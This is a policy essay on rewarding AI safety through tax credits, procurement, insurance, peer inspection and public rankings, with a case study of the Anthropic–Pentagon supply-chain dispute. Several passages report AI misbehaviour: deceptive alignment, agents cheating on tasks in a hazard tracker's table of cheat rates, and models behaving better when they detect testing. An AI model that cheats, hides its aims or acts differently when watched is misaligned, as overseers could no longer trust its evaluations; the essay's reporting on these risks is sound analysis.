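Lighter supervision costs a government little, but developers may not value it much. A government that wants to offer more can refund part of what developers spend on safety research, give a discount to customers who buy certified AI systems, or buy from certified developers itself.

### The case for "catalytic regulation"

In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues for all three. He uses the title phrase to mean rewards that steer market forces towards safety. Many American policymakers see AI as a race against China and oppose anything that might slow American companies down. Tax credits and purchasing preferences restrict nobody, so he thinks they have a better chance of passing than mandates. He also argues that nobody yet knows enough about making AI safe to write good mandates,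 and that rewards could pay for the research that future laws will need.

Arbel sees little downside to offering rewards, because a government can still regulate later. But companies could cite the rewards as a reason to delay regulation. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 may have hoped to use those commitments the same way.

The tax proposals come from *Racing to Safety*, an article by Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal-Cohen. They estimate that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. They propose one tax credit for safety research and another for buyers of secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety research. An earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025), also included escalating tax penalties. The threat of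 losing past credits gives developers more reason to be careful but also more reason to hide accidents, so the policy needs compulsory incident reporting too.

Arbel argues that a tax credit would change how frontier developers spend their money, even though they already have plenty. He notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and later gave it only 1% to 2%. If safety research became a quarter cheaper, a research director might allocate the next cluster of chips differently. But the credit covers only spending on chips and staff. It doesn't compensate a company for falling behind its rivals in the meantime, which may be the larger burden of compliance.

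### What the orphan drug credit achieved

Arbel's model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which Congress passed because drug companies were neglecting rare diseases. Only 10 drugs for such diseases had come to market in the previous decade. The act gave companies an income tax credit for half the cost of testing a drug on patients. It also stopped competitors from selling the same drug for the same disease for seven years. Since 1984, a disease has generally counted as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans.

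In *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* (2006), the economist Wesley Yin compared rare diseases with slightly more common ones that didn't qualify, and estimated that the act raised the yearly number of new trials for long-recognized rare diseases by 68%. The increase lasted only for the more common of these diseases. For the rarest, companies ran a burst of trials soon after the act passed, probably on drugs they had developed earlier and shelved.

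Yin (2008) explains in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* that a tax credit lowers a company's costs but leaves its revenue unchanged, so it is less effective where there is little revenue to earn. In AI, a credit might likewise encourage a lot of research on making models more reliable, which customers will pay for, but much less on preventing rare disasters.

The 68% also covers the whole act, and the credit was only one part of it. *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases* (Alonso Ruiz, Large and colleagues, 2023) lists other laws, public research and patient groups as possible causes of the growth in orphan drugs. Yin's comparison accounts for some of these, but not for efforts aimed only at rare diseases.

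Congress cut the credit from 50% to 25% in 2017, which allowed another test of its effect. Yang's 2022 master's thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction*, linked the cut to a fall in the number of drugs in development, but the fall was not statistically significant and the sample was small. According to BioCentury's *Not so bad*, drug developers and policy scholars had expected little change because other incentives were stronger. But a patient group and a biotechnology trade association, both of which want to keep the credit, concluded that companies would have developed a third fewer treatments without it, as reported in MDedge's *White Paper Affirms Value of Orphan Drug Tax Credit in Promoting R&D*. Yin's studies are better evidence, and they support a real effect of uncertain size.

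The credit also became expensive. In 2006, Yin cited a federal projection that it would cost nearly $1 billion over the next ten years. By 2017, Congress expected to save $32.5 billion over ten years by halving it, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. Lawmakers who create a credit for AI safety should cap its yearly cost.

### Paying for research that companies already do

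*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, would refund 25% of spending on eight kinds of safety and security research. A tax credit wastes money when it pays for research that a company would have done anyway.

Suppose a developer already spends $100 million a year on such research. With a 25% credit, each dollar of research costs it 75 cents. If it keeps paying $100 million of its own money, its research rises to about $133 million ($100 million divided by 0.75), and the government pays the other $33 million. Of that, $25 million is for research the company was already doing.

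Now suppose the credit applies only to spending above the first $100 million. Each dollar of research above that still costs the company 75 cents, so it has the same reason to expand. If it again spends $133 million, the government pays only about $8 million.

Both results assume that research grows by about 1% for each 1% fall in its price. The table shows what happens if the company responds more weakly or more strongly:

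| Growth in research for each 1% fall in price | Extra research | Cost of a credit on all spending | Cost of a credit on the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $25 million | $0 |
| 0.5% | $15 million | $29 million | $4 million |
| 1% | $33 million | $33 million | $8 million |
| 2% | $78 million | $44 million | $19 million |

Nobody has measured how AI developers would respond. *The effects on clinical trial activity of direct funding and taxation policy*, a systematic review, reports that an Australian tax break from 1985 led companies to invest an extra $1.67 million for every $10 million of expenditure. The reviewers call this a high rate, but it is well below the response in the main example.

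To pay only for the increase, the government has to decide what a company would have spent without the credit. ARI would require each company to spend more than it did the year before. If the credit then applied to all of a company's research spending, a company that went from $100 million to $101 million would collect about $25 million for $1 million of extra research. If the credit covered only the increase, a company could alternate between spending $50 million and $150 million a year and collect $25 million every second year without doing any more research overall.

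An average over several years makes this harder. In 2017, the Senate considered limiting the 50% orphan drug credit to spending above half of a company's average for the previous three years, as RAPS (2017) reported. A company that spent a steady $100 million a year would have received $25 million a year instead of $50 million. Each extra dollar of research would have earned 50 cents in credit, but it would also have raised the average for the next three years and reduced later credits by 25 cents in total. The net credit would have been about 25 cents per extra dollar, half the stated rate.

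A simpler solution is to fix the baseline at what each company spent before anyone proposed the credit. A careful developer would then have a high baseline and might get less than a careless one that was catching up. The careful developer could fairly complain, but the money would go to the companies whose behavior it changed the most.

A developer that makes a loss owes no income tax, so an ordinary credit gives it nothing right away. Drug companies can carry unused orphan drug credits forward to later years, but a developer racing its competitors might care little about tax savings that far off. The government may therefore have to pay the credit in cash.

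### Telling safety research from capability research

Arbel thinks the most serious objection to a research credit is that officials may be unable to tell safety research from research that only makes models more capable. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and easier to sell. ARI's eight categories include research on how people and AI work together, which could cover much of ordinary chatbot design.

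He answers that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so they would gain little from an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy, and they would risk their reputations. But a company could simply relabel research it is already doing, which takes little more than an accountant's time. If a developer relabeled $40 million of capability research as safety research, it would collect $10 million. Limiting the credit to increases in safety spending wouldn't prevent this, because the relabeled spending would look like an increase.

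Drug companies did something similar by dividing common diseases into subgroups of fewer than 200,000 patients. In 2006, Yin estimated that about 25% of the trials generated by the act involved these artificial divisions, and that relabeling of trials that companies would have run anyway accounted for at least 10% of the act's effect. *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (Yin, 2009) reports less waste. It estimates that half of the extra research went to rare subdivisions of common diseases, but that companies would have done only 10% of that half without the act. The waste was therefore 5% of the total, which is tolerable. Officials who reward AI safety work could waste more, because drug regulators can at least ask how many people have a disease, and no comparable number separates safety from capability.

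In a 2025 draft, Eyal and Arbel propose starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, and refining them later. Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, warns that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI. It might be better to start with a short list of work that has little commercial use, such as outside audits, tests for biological weapons risks and grants to independent researchers. ARI would also require companies to publish their findings, except details that must stay secret for security reasons, so other researchers could see what the public had paid for.

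### A discount for buyers

A credit for buyers depends on the finished product, so no one has to classify research. Arbel gives the example of a 10% tax credit on each token, the unit of text that developers charge for. A business that spent $1 million a year on a certified system would get $100,000 back, but nothing if it chose an uncertified rival. According to Narotzki, the draft would base certification on standards from bodies such as NIST, the American standards agency, or the international organization ISO.

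Arbel compares a tax credit for AI buyers to American tax credits for energy-efficient products. He writes that Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers redesigned their products to qualify, and that a buyers' credit could influence foreign AI developers in the same way. A credit for American research would have much less effect on them.

The discount could be expensive. If American customers spent $10 billion a year on certified systems, a 10% credit would cost $1 billion, and much of it would go to customers who would have bought those systems anyway. Once every leading developer had a certificate, the credit would favor none of them and would only subsidize the use of AI, bringing in more revenue for the companies in the race. To prevent this, the government would have to keep raising the standard or end the credit once most developers had met it.

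The discount also depends on whether certifiers can check what matters. Arbel's list includes resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. There is no agreed test for this. He proposes starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year.

### Purchasing as a reward

Governments are also large customers. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" for developers that lead on safety, with priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. A government can build safety into its purchases in several ways:

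| Method | How it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | Only certified developers may bid | Too few companies bid, so prices rise |
| Points in a tender | Evidence of safety adds to a bid's score, alongside price and quality | The points are too few to change who wins |
| Guaranteed order | The government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a set standard | Developers doubt the promise, or build a product that only passes the test |

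The number of points awarded for evidence of safety determines how much more a careful developer can charge and still win. Suppose two bids are equal in quality and price counts for 50 points out of 100. The lower bid, at $100 million, gets all 50, and a bid of $120 million gets 50 × 100/120, or about 42. If only the higher bidder has good evidence of safety, it loses if that evidence earns 5 points and wins if it earns 10. With 10 points, it could have charged up to $125 million.

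A government's promise to buy a product works best when nobody knows which company will solve a problem. Arbel gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government used its purchasing power to encourage companies to develop COVID-19 vaccines. A government could similarly promise to buy the first reliable tool for detecting deception in AI models.

He also wants to let developers profit from safety techniques they share. They could patent a technique but would have to license it to everyone for a modest fee. This would reward the inventor, but the fees would make it more expensive for careless rivals to become safer.

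Some governments already ask for evidence of safety when they buy AI systems. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems before using them, such as those that play the main role in decisions affecting people's rights or safety. A companion memo covered the contracts for buying such systems. In December 2025, the office told agencies that buy language models to ask for documents such as a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits, but the main aim was to keep out politically biased models. The European Union offers public bodies optional template contract clauses that require sellers to manage risks and provide technical documentation. These rules set a minimum for particular purchases, so they give developers little reason to do more.

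Even a large contract may be a modest reward. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). If a developer kept a fifth of such a contract as profit, it would earn $40 million, far less than the $120 million a year that compliance cost in the earlier example. But a government can do much more damage by turning against a supplier, as the Pentagon soon did with Anthropic.

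### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War), told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24, he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept such a term. The company refused on February 26.

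The government then went far beyond canceling a contract. President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials more often apply the label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. The department could instead have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, according to the legal blog Notice & Comment.

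On March 6, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. By September it had stopped using them, including in the Maven Smart System, a military platform made by Palantir. OpenAI was the rival that most visibly won work. Within hours of the break, it had announced its deal to supply classified networks.

The government had made two designations under different laws, which Anthropic (2026) distinguishes in its court brief, so the company challenged them in two courts:

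| 2026 | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| March | Blocked one designation while the case continued | |
| April | | Refused to pause the other designation |
| August | Ruled against the government | |
| September | | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

In August, the California judge, Rita Lin, called the government's evidence "slim". She found the designation "illegal and baseless" and an act of unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's (2026) *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

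The appeals court was more deferential to the government from the start. In April, it sided with the government after weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict, MeriTalk reported. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25, Katsas and Rao ruled, over Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a national security risk under the law.

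The judges saw the dispute differently, but both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. The ban on contractors is narrower than the one first announced. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that government lawyers told the California court that the designation at issue there did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

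On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, warns of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. That court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

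### What the dispute means for purchasing rewards

A large buyer can evidently penalize a developer for limiting what customers do with its models, but that differs from penalizing a developer for meeting a technical safety standard. Anthropic's two limits concerned how the military would use Claude, and the Pentagon did not object to tests for dangerous abilities or better protection of model weights. A company could meet a demanding standard on both and still allow its models to be used for surveillance. OpenAI's deal also doesn't prove that the less careful company won, since OpenAI may have negotiated limits of its own.

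But the two matters can overlap. Many safeguards work by making a model refuse certain requests, and a buyer that wants complete control could see any refusal as a defect. Katsas's worry that Claude might not do what the government wants could apply to those safeguards too. A developer that depends on such a buyer has a reason to weaken its safeguards.

Political control of purchasing also makes the reward less reliable. A developer won't spend years qualifying for a preference that a new official could cancel in a week. Legislators could reduce this risk by putting the safety conditions into law and having an independent body decide who meets them. They could also require an agency that dislikes a developer's terms to buy from someone else, as other customers do.

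## Use insurers, customers and public rankings

Private companies can reward careful developers without waiting for a government to act. An insurer can charge a careful developer less, a business can pay more for a safer model, and a public ranking can help customers and recruits see which developers are more careful. Insurers, customers and recruits all need good evidence of how careful a developer is, and a reason to act on it.

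### How insurance can reward care

An insurer pays when a customer causes an accident, so it saves money when customers avoid them. Before selling a policy, it can ask about safeguards and refuse companies that lack essential ones. It can then inspect the companies it insures, charge careful ones less, and reject claims from those that break the policy's terms. LawAI notes that car insurers encourage care through safety training and devices that track how people drive.

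But insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he also describes cases where insurers failed.

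Suppose an accident would cost outsiders $1 billion, and that each year a careless company has a 3% chance of causing one and a careful company has a 1% chance. The table shows how much a company saves by being careful, before subtracting the cost of that care. As in earlier examples, 95% of careful companies pass the insurer's check.

| Situation | Average yearly saving from care |
|---|---|
| No insurance, and the company could pay the full $1 billion | $20 million |
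| No insurance, and the company could pay only $300 million | $6 million |
| Full insurance at one price for everyone | Nothing |
| Full insurance, $20 million discount for passing, 35% of careless companies pass | $12 million |
| Full insurance, $20 million discount for passing, 5% of careless companies pass | $18 million |

Here insurance weakens the incentive to be careful for a company that could have paid for the accident itself, but strengthens it for one that would have gone bankrupt, as long as the insurer can tell whether the company is careful. Trout similarly concludes that insurance is most useful against catastrophes that hit outsiders, and less so against faulty products, because unhappy customers already punish the seller.

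### Whether frontier AI is insurable

Insurance can reward developers for taking care only if they would otherwise have to pay for the harm they cause. Courts have not yet settled how much of that harm developers must pay for, and contracts shift much of the cost to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Other developers have comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A customer's insurer may therefore reward the customer for using AI carefully without rewarding the developer.

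Under negligence liability, courts often judge a company's care against the usual practice in its industry, so an insurer that covered every frontier developer could keep claims low by keeping that standard low. Trout expects such an insurer to bring lagging developers up to the norm but to have less interest in safety research that would raise it. He prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

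Insurers also need to see how careful their customers are. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London insurance market in 2025, it found that most answers about AI rested on opinion. Cyber insurance has had the same weakness for years. CSIS describes a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. The business was still profitable. Trout reports that even in 2017, the year of the huge WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, losses came to only 32.4% of premiums. Evidently, insurers can make money from a risk without being good at telling careful customers from careless ones.

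Finally, insurers have to be able to price the losses. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability. AI failed three and was under strain on five. Two of the failures concerned the size of the largest possible loss and how little insurers know about their customers' use of AI. CSIS is inconsistent about the third.

The largest possible loss is a problem for insurers partly because many businesses use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million because of AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays an average of $10 million a year, and pays over $20 million less than once in 500 years. If every loss comes from a defect in one shared model, the average is the same, but the insurer pays $1 billion about once in 100 years and nothing in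 the other years. It then needs far more capital to survive the year of the loss, and has to charge customers for the expense of holding that capital.

A catastrophic AI incident could also exceed insurers' capacity. Anthropic gave this warning in the prospectus for its stock market listing, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic's insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025.

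Trout's history of insurance suggests that insurers price uncertain dangers reasonably well once they have identified them, but fail badly with dangers they never considered. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes a similar exercise for AI.

### What insurers offered in 2026

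Most insurance activity in 2026 moved away from rewarding compliance. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied to exclude AI from their standard business policies, and state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April. Three template exclusions for generative AI became available in January. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (Carrier Management, 2026). The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted wording that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

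An exclusion like this treats careful and careless companies the same. It is unclear how many insurers will use the exclusions they have filed. AIG has said it has no current plans to, and one of the people who wrote the templates didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to a July article in Carrier Management. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears that AI will become uninsurable are exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already pay some claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance.

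Specialist insurers have begun to sell AI cover, and some reward careful companies. AIUC covers a company for up to $50 million if its AI agents meet a standard called AIUC-1, which outside evaluators check every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. Munich Re agrees on a target for an AI system's accuracy and pays if the system falls short. Beazley asks about a company's AI governance before selling cover. In November, Cowbell announced a policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

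There is little public evidence that premiums vary with safety practice. In AIUC's case, the reward is being able to buy the policy at all. CSIS suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage lower premiums for certified systems, but presents this as an idea for the future. Fathom, a nonprofit with a stake in certification, sponsored CSIS's research, so CSIS had good reason to mention any existing discounts.

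These policies are also too small to influence a frontier developer. Trout expects insurers to charge about 6% to 10% of the policy's limit for covering catastrophic AI risks. At 10%, a $50 million policy would cost $5 million a year. Even getting it free would save a careful developer far less than the $120 million compliance cost in the earlier example. A $2 billion policy at the same rate would cost $200 million, so a half-price offer would save the developer $100 million.

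Trout would therefore require the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes. They could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the firm it insures. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, but a captive has little reason to be stricter than its parent.

Trout expects that ordinary insurers would refuse to sell cover above about $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government would have to make insurers provide the cover jointly. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to check that the others are careful.

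The main weakness of this plan is how premiums would be set. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could judge the risk of an individual developer. Trout replies that insurers could still base premiums on a developer's size and how customers use its models. That might discourage hasty expansion, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. The mutual would need good inspections before its premiums could reward care.

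### How nuclear operators inspect each other

American nuclear operators have had both a mutual insurer and inspections by their peers for decades. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they realized that one company's failure could hurt them all, and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant has been a member. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how the system works:

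1. INPO and the operators write performance objectives, which often go beyond the law.
2. A team that includes staff from other operators inspects each plant.
3. INPO gives the plant a written report and a numerical rating. Members keep these confidential, but INPO encourages plants to show them to the government's inspectors.
4. If an operator doesn't fix a serious problem, INPO takes it up with the chief executive and then the board. As a last resort, it can suspend the operator's membership.

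As of 2007, INPO had never suspended anyone. Much of the pressure comes from other chief executives, who have to attend a meeting about the inspections. The head of a badly run plant must explain its problems to them, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

Insurance adds to the pressure. Members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, let NEIL read INPO's reports and check them for anything that could affect their insurability. NEIL provides essentially all property insurance for US nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *AM Best gives Nuclear Electric Insurance Excellent rating* (2019), so an operator that lost its cover would have almost nowhere else to buy it.

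INPO describes this as a link between its reports and the ability to get insurance, which is different from a discount for a good rating. The link to price is clearer at American Nuclear Insurers, a separate company that sells liability cover. Trout writes that the company employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases premiums partly on a rating from those inspections.

Plants improved after 1979. In the early 1980s, a typical plant ran at 63% of its capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant ran at over 91% and most had none. INPO wasn't solely responsible, since operators also gained experience and earned more when their plants ran without interruption. Its inspections also failed to prevent a serious lapse at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where the lid of the reactor vessel had badly corroded by 2002. INPO afterwards called this a defining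 moment for the industry and began to examine safety culture more closely.

Utility executives told Claims Journal that INPO works because of peer pressure, not federal authority or fines. But they also answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which sorts reactors into five performance categories. Reactors in the lowest category must shut down. In the NRC's 2026 assessment, no reactor was in the bottom three. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling in 2010, its co-chairman said the body would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation.

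An AI version would be harder to run. INPO's members promise not to use what they learn from each other for commercial advantage, which is easier for electricity companies than for AI developers racing to release the next model. AI developers could start with subjects that reveal few commercial secrets, such as protecting model weights and responding to incidents. They would also need a regulator that could act if peer pressure failed. The European Commission can take a model off the market, but the White House accord has no comparable penalty.

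### When customers pay for safety

Customers have a reason to pay for safety if an unsafe product would hurt them and they can recognize a safe one. Arbel uses two well-known examples from the car industry. In 1956, Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 as part of a safety campaign led by Robert McNamara. It gained no advantage over its rivals, and Henry Ford II reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." In 1959, Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard and let other companies copy it. Volvo went on to become one of the best-known car brands.

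Arbel concludes that AI needs its "Volvo moment", but comparing Volvo with Ford can't show how much the seat belt helped Volvo's sales, because the two companies sold very different cars and Arbel gives no sales figures. The difference in their approaches may still be useful to AI developers. Ford asked each customer to decide whether safety was worth paying for, while Volvo built it into the product and its reputation.

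Car buyers have a reason to pay for seat belts because seat belts protect them too, but a business that buys a chatbot gains almost nothing from a safeguard that stops strangers from making biological weapons, so it has little reason to pay for one. It has more reason to pay for a model that doesn't leak the business's data or delete its files. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that businesses can even profit from using AI agents whose work nobody has checked, because others bear part of the risk.

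Customers may not pay even for safety that benefits them if they can't tell which systems are safe. Suppose a business would pay an extra $100,000 a year for a safe system, and half the systems on the market are safe. If the business can't tell which ones, it will pay at most $50,000 extra for any of them. A developer that spends $70,000 per customer on safety then loses $20,000, while a careless one keeps the $50,000. Careful developers will cut their spending or leave, and soon no one will pay extra. With a reliable certificate, the business could pay a careful developer between $70,000 and $100,000 extra, and both would be better off.

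Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, think this is already happening in AI. They cite a survey of 56 people in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. They also point out that publishing a model's weaknesses helps the developer's competitors and people who might sue it, which a developer can avoid by keeping quiet. They argue for certification but don't measure what buyers pay.

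Evidence on what business buyers would pay for certified safety is mostly indirect. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more to have generative AI explicitly covered. They want compensation if something goes wrong, which isn't the same as wanting safer AI. ElevenLabs got insurance in return for going through certification, and businesses often refuse to work with uninsured suppliers. A certificate might therefore help a company win customers even if it can't charge them more.

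Large customers could demand more from frontier developers, but they have few to choose from. CSIS reports that big companies routinely accept liability terms from these developers that they would refuse from other suppliers. A direct test of whether customers pay more for certified systems would compare what similar businesses pay for a system before and after it earns a certificate with what they pay over the same period for a rival system that never gets one.

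### What rankings and awards can do

A ranking lets customers and recruits compare developers easily. The best-known ranking is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the 2025 editions, the institute collected public documents and sent companies a questionnaire. Outside experts then gave each company letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment and governance.

Gray Swan, a security startup, takes a different approach in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in early December 2026. It tests how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

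| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's two models are nearly at opposite ends of the tracker's ranking, so a customer who relied on the company's reputation could be badly misled. xAI did poorly in both rankings. Anthropic came first in the index's summer 2026 edition but behind OpenAI in the tracker. The rankings can differ because the index grades how a company manages many kinds of risk, while the tracker measures one kind of bad behavior in particular models. A model that rarely cheats could still help someone carry out a cyberattack.

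There is no good evidence yet that either ranking has changed sales, hiring or conduct. The tracker is only days old. The index is older, but xAI went from a D in 2025 to a failing grade in 2026, so the bad grade evidently didn't make it improve. Amodei's account of recruits who chose Anthropic for its safety practices suggests that reputation can influence hiring, but he doesn't attribute their choice to a ranking.

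Awards have a somewhat better record. The US government created the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award in 1987 to encourage companies to improve their products and services. It carries no cash prize, yet Arbel cites an estimate that its benefits were about 820 times its costs, mainly because companies improved their processes while trying to win. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the award, commissioned the estimate. Better quality also tends to pay for itself, so some of these companies might have made the same improvements without an award. It is harder to use an award to encourage precautions that would make an AI developer fall behind its competitors.

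Arbel proposes one anyway, for about three organizations a year, on condition that winners publish some of their safety practices. Companies can game a ranking in the same ways as an audit, by publishing policies they ignore or training a model on the test, although Arbel argues that they can't reliably fake prestige. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also warn that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. A ranker that hopes to sell services to the companies it ranks may also have a conflict of interest.

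A ranker should score each model separately and, like an auditor, keep some of its tests secret. It can also compare its scores with customers' incident reports to check whether models that score well cause fewer problems in practice.

Car safety ratings show that a ranking can influence product design when its funders have money at stake. American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and CSIS credits its crash-test ratings with shaping car design for decades. The insurers paid for crashes, so they had a direct interest in accurate ratings. AI insurers would have a similar interest if they covered enough of the losses, but limits of $50 million per customer give them much less reason to pay for years of independent testing.

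## Deal with careless members and with firms that stay outside

A voluntary scheme attracts some companies that want its label more than they want to be careful, and it puts off others that don't want to slow down. The best evidence on careless members comes from the chemical industry, where researchers could use government records to measure how much each member polluted.

### What Responsible Care did for its members

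In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so careful companies suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. In October 1989, the industry's main American trade association set up Responsible Care, a program of more than 100 management practices, and required all its members to adopt it.

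In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the program made its members cleaner. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the federal Toxic Release Inventory, which records what factories emit. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected that year from a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

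The companies in the program were dirtier than comparable companies outside it. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. Some probably joined to protect a valuable name. Dirty companies had another motive, since after an accident they could cite their membership as evidence that they had followed accepted practice. This is adverse selection, in which a scheme tends to attract the least deserving members because they gain the most from its label.

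Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members sped up while members kept to their old pace. King and Lenox suggest one possible reason is that the program turned public attention towards companies without the label.

The evidence that membership did harm is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That comparison depends on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. But none of the tests found that members improved faster.

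Each member company assessed its own progress once a year, and the trade association had never expelled one for falling short. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The practices were also vague about results, so a company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

### What outside certification changed

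By 2002 the industry had responded to the criticism by replacing its old codes with a new management system and adding a security program that outsiders had to verify, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed third-party certification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his research with helping the program achieve its promise.

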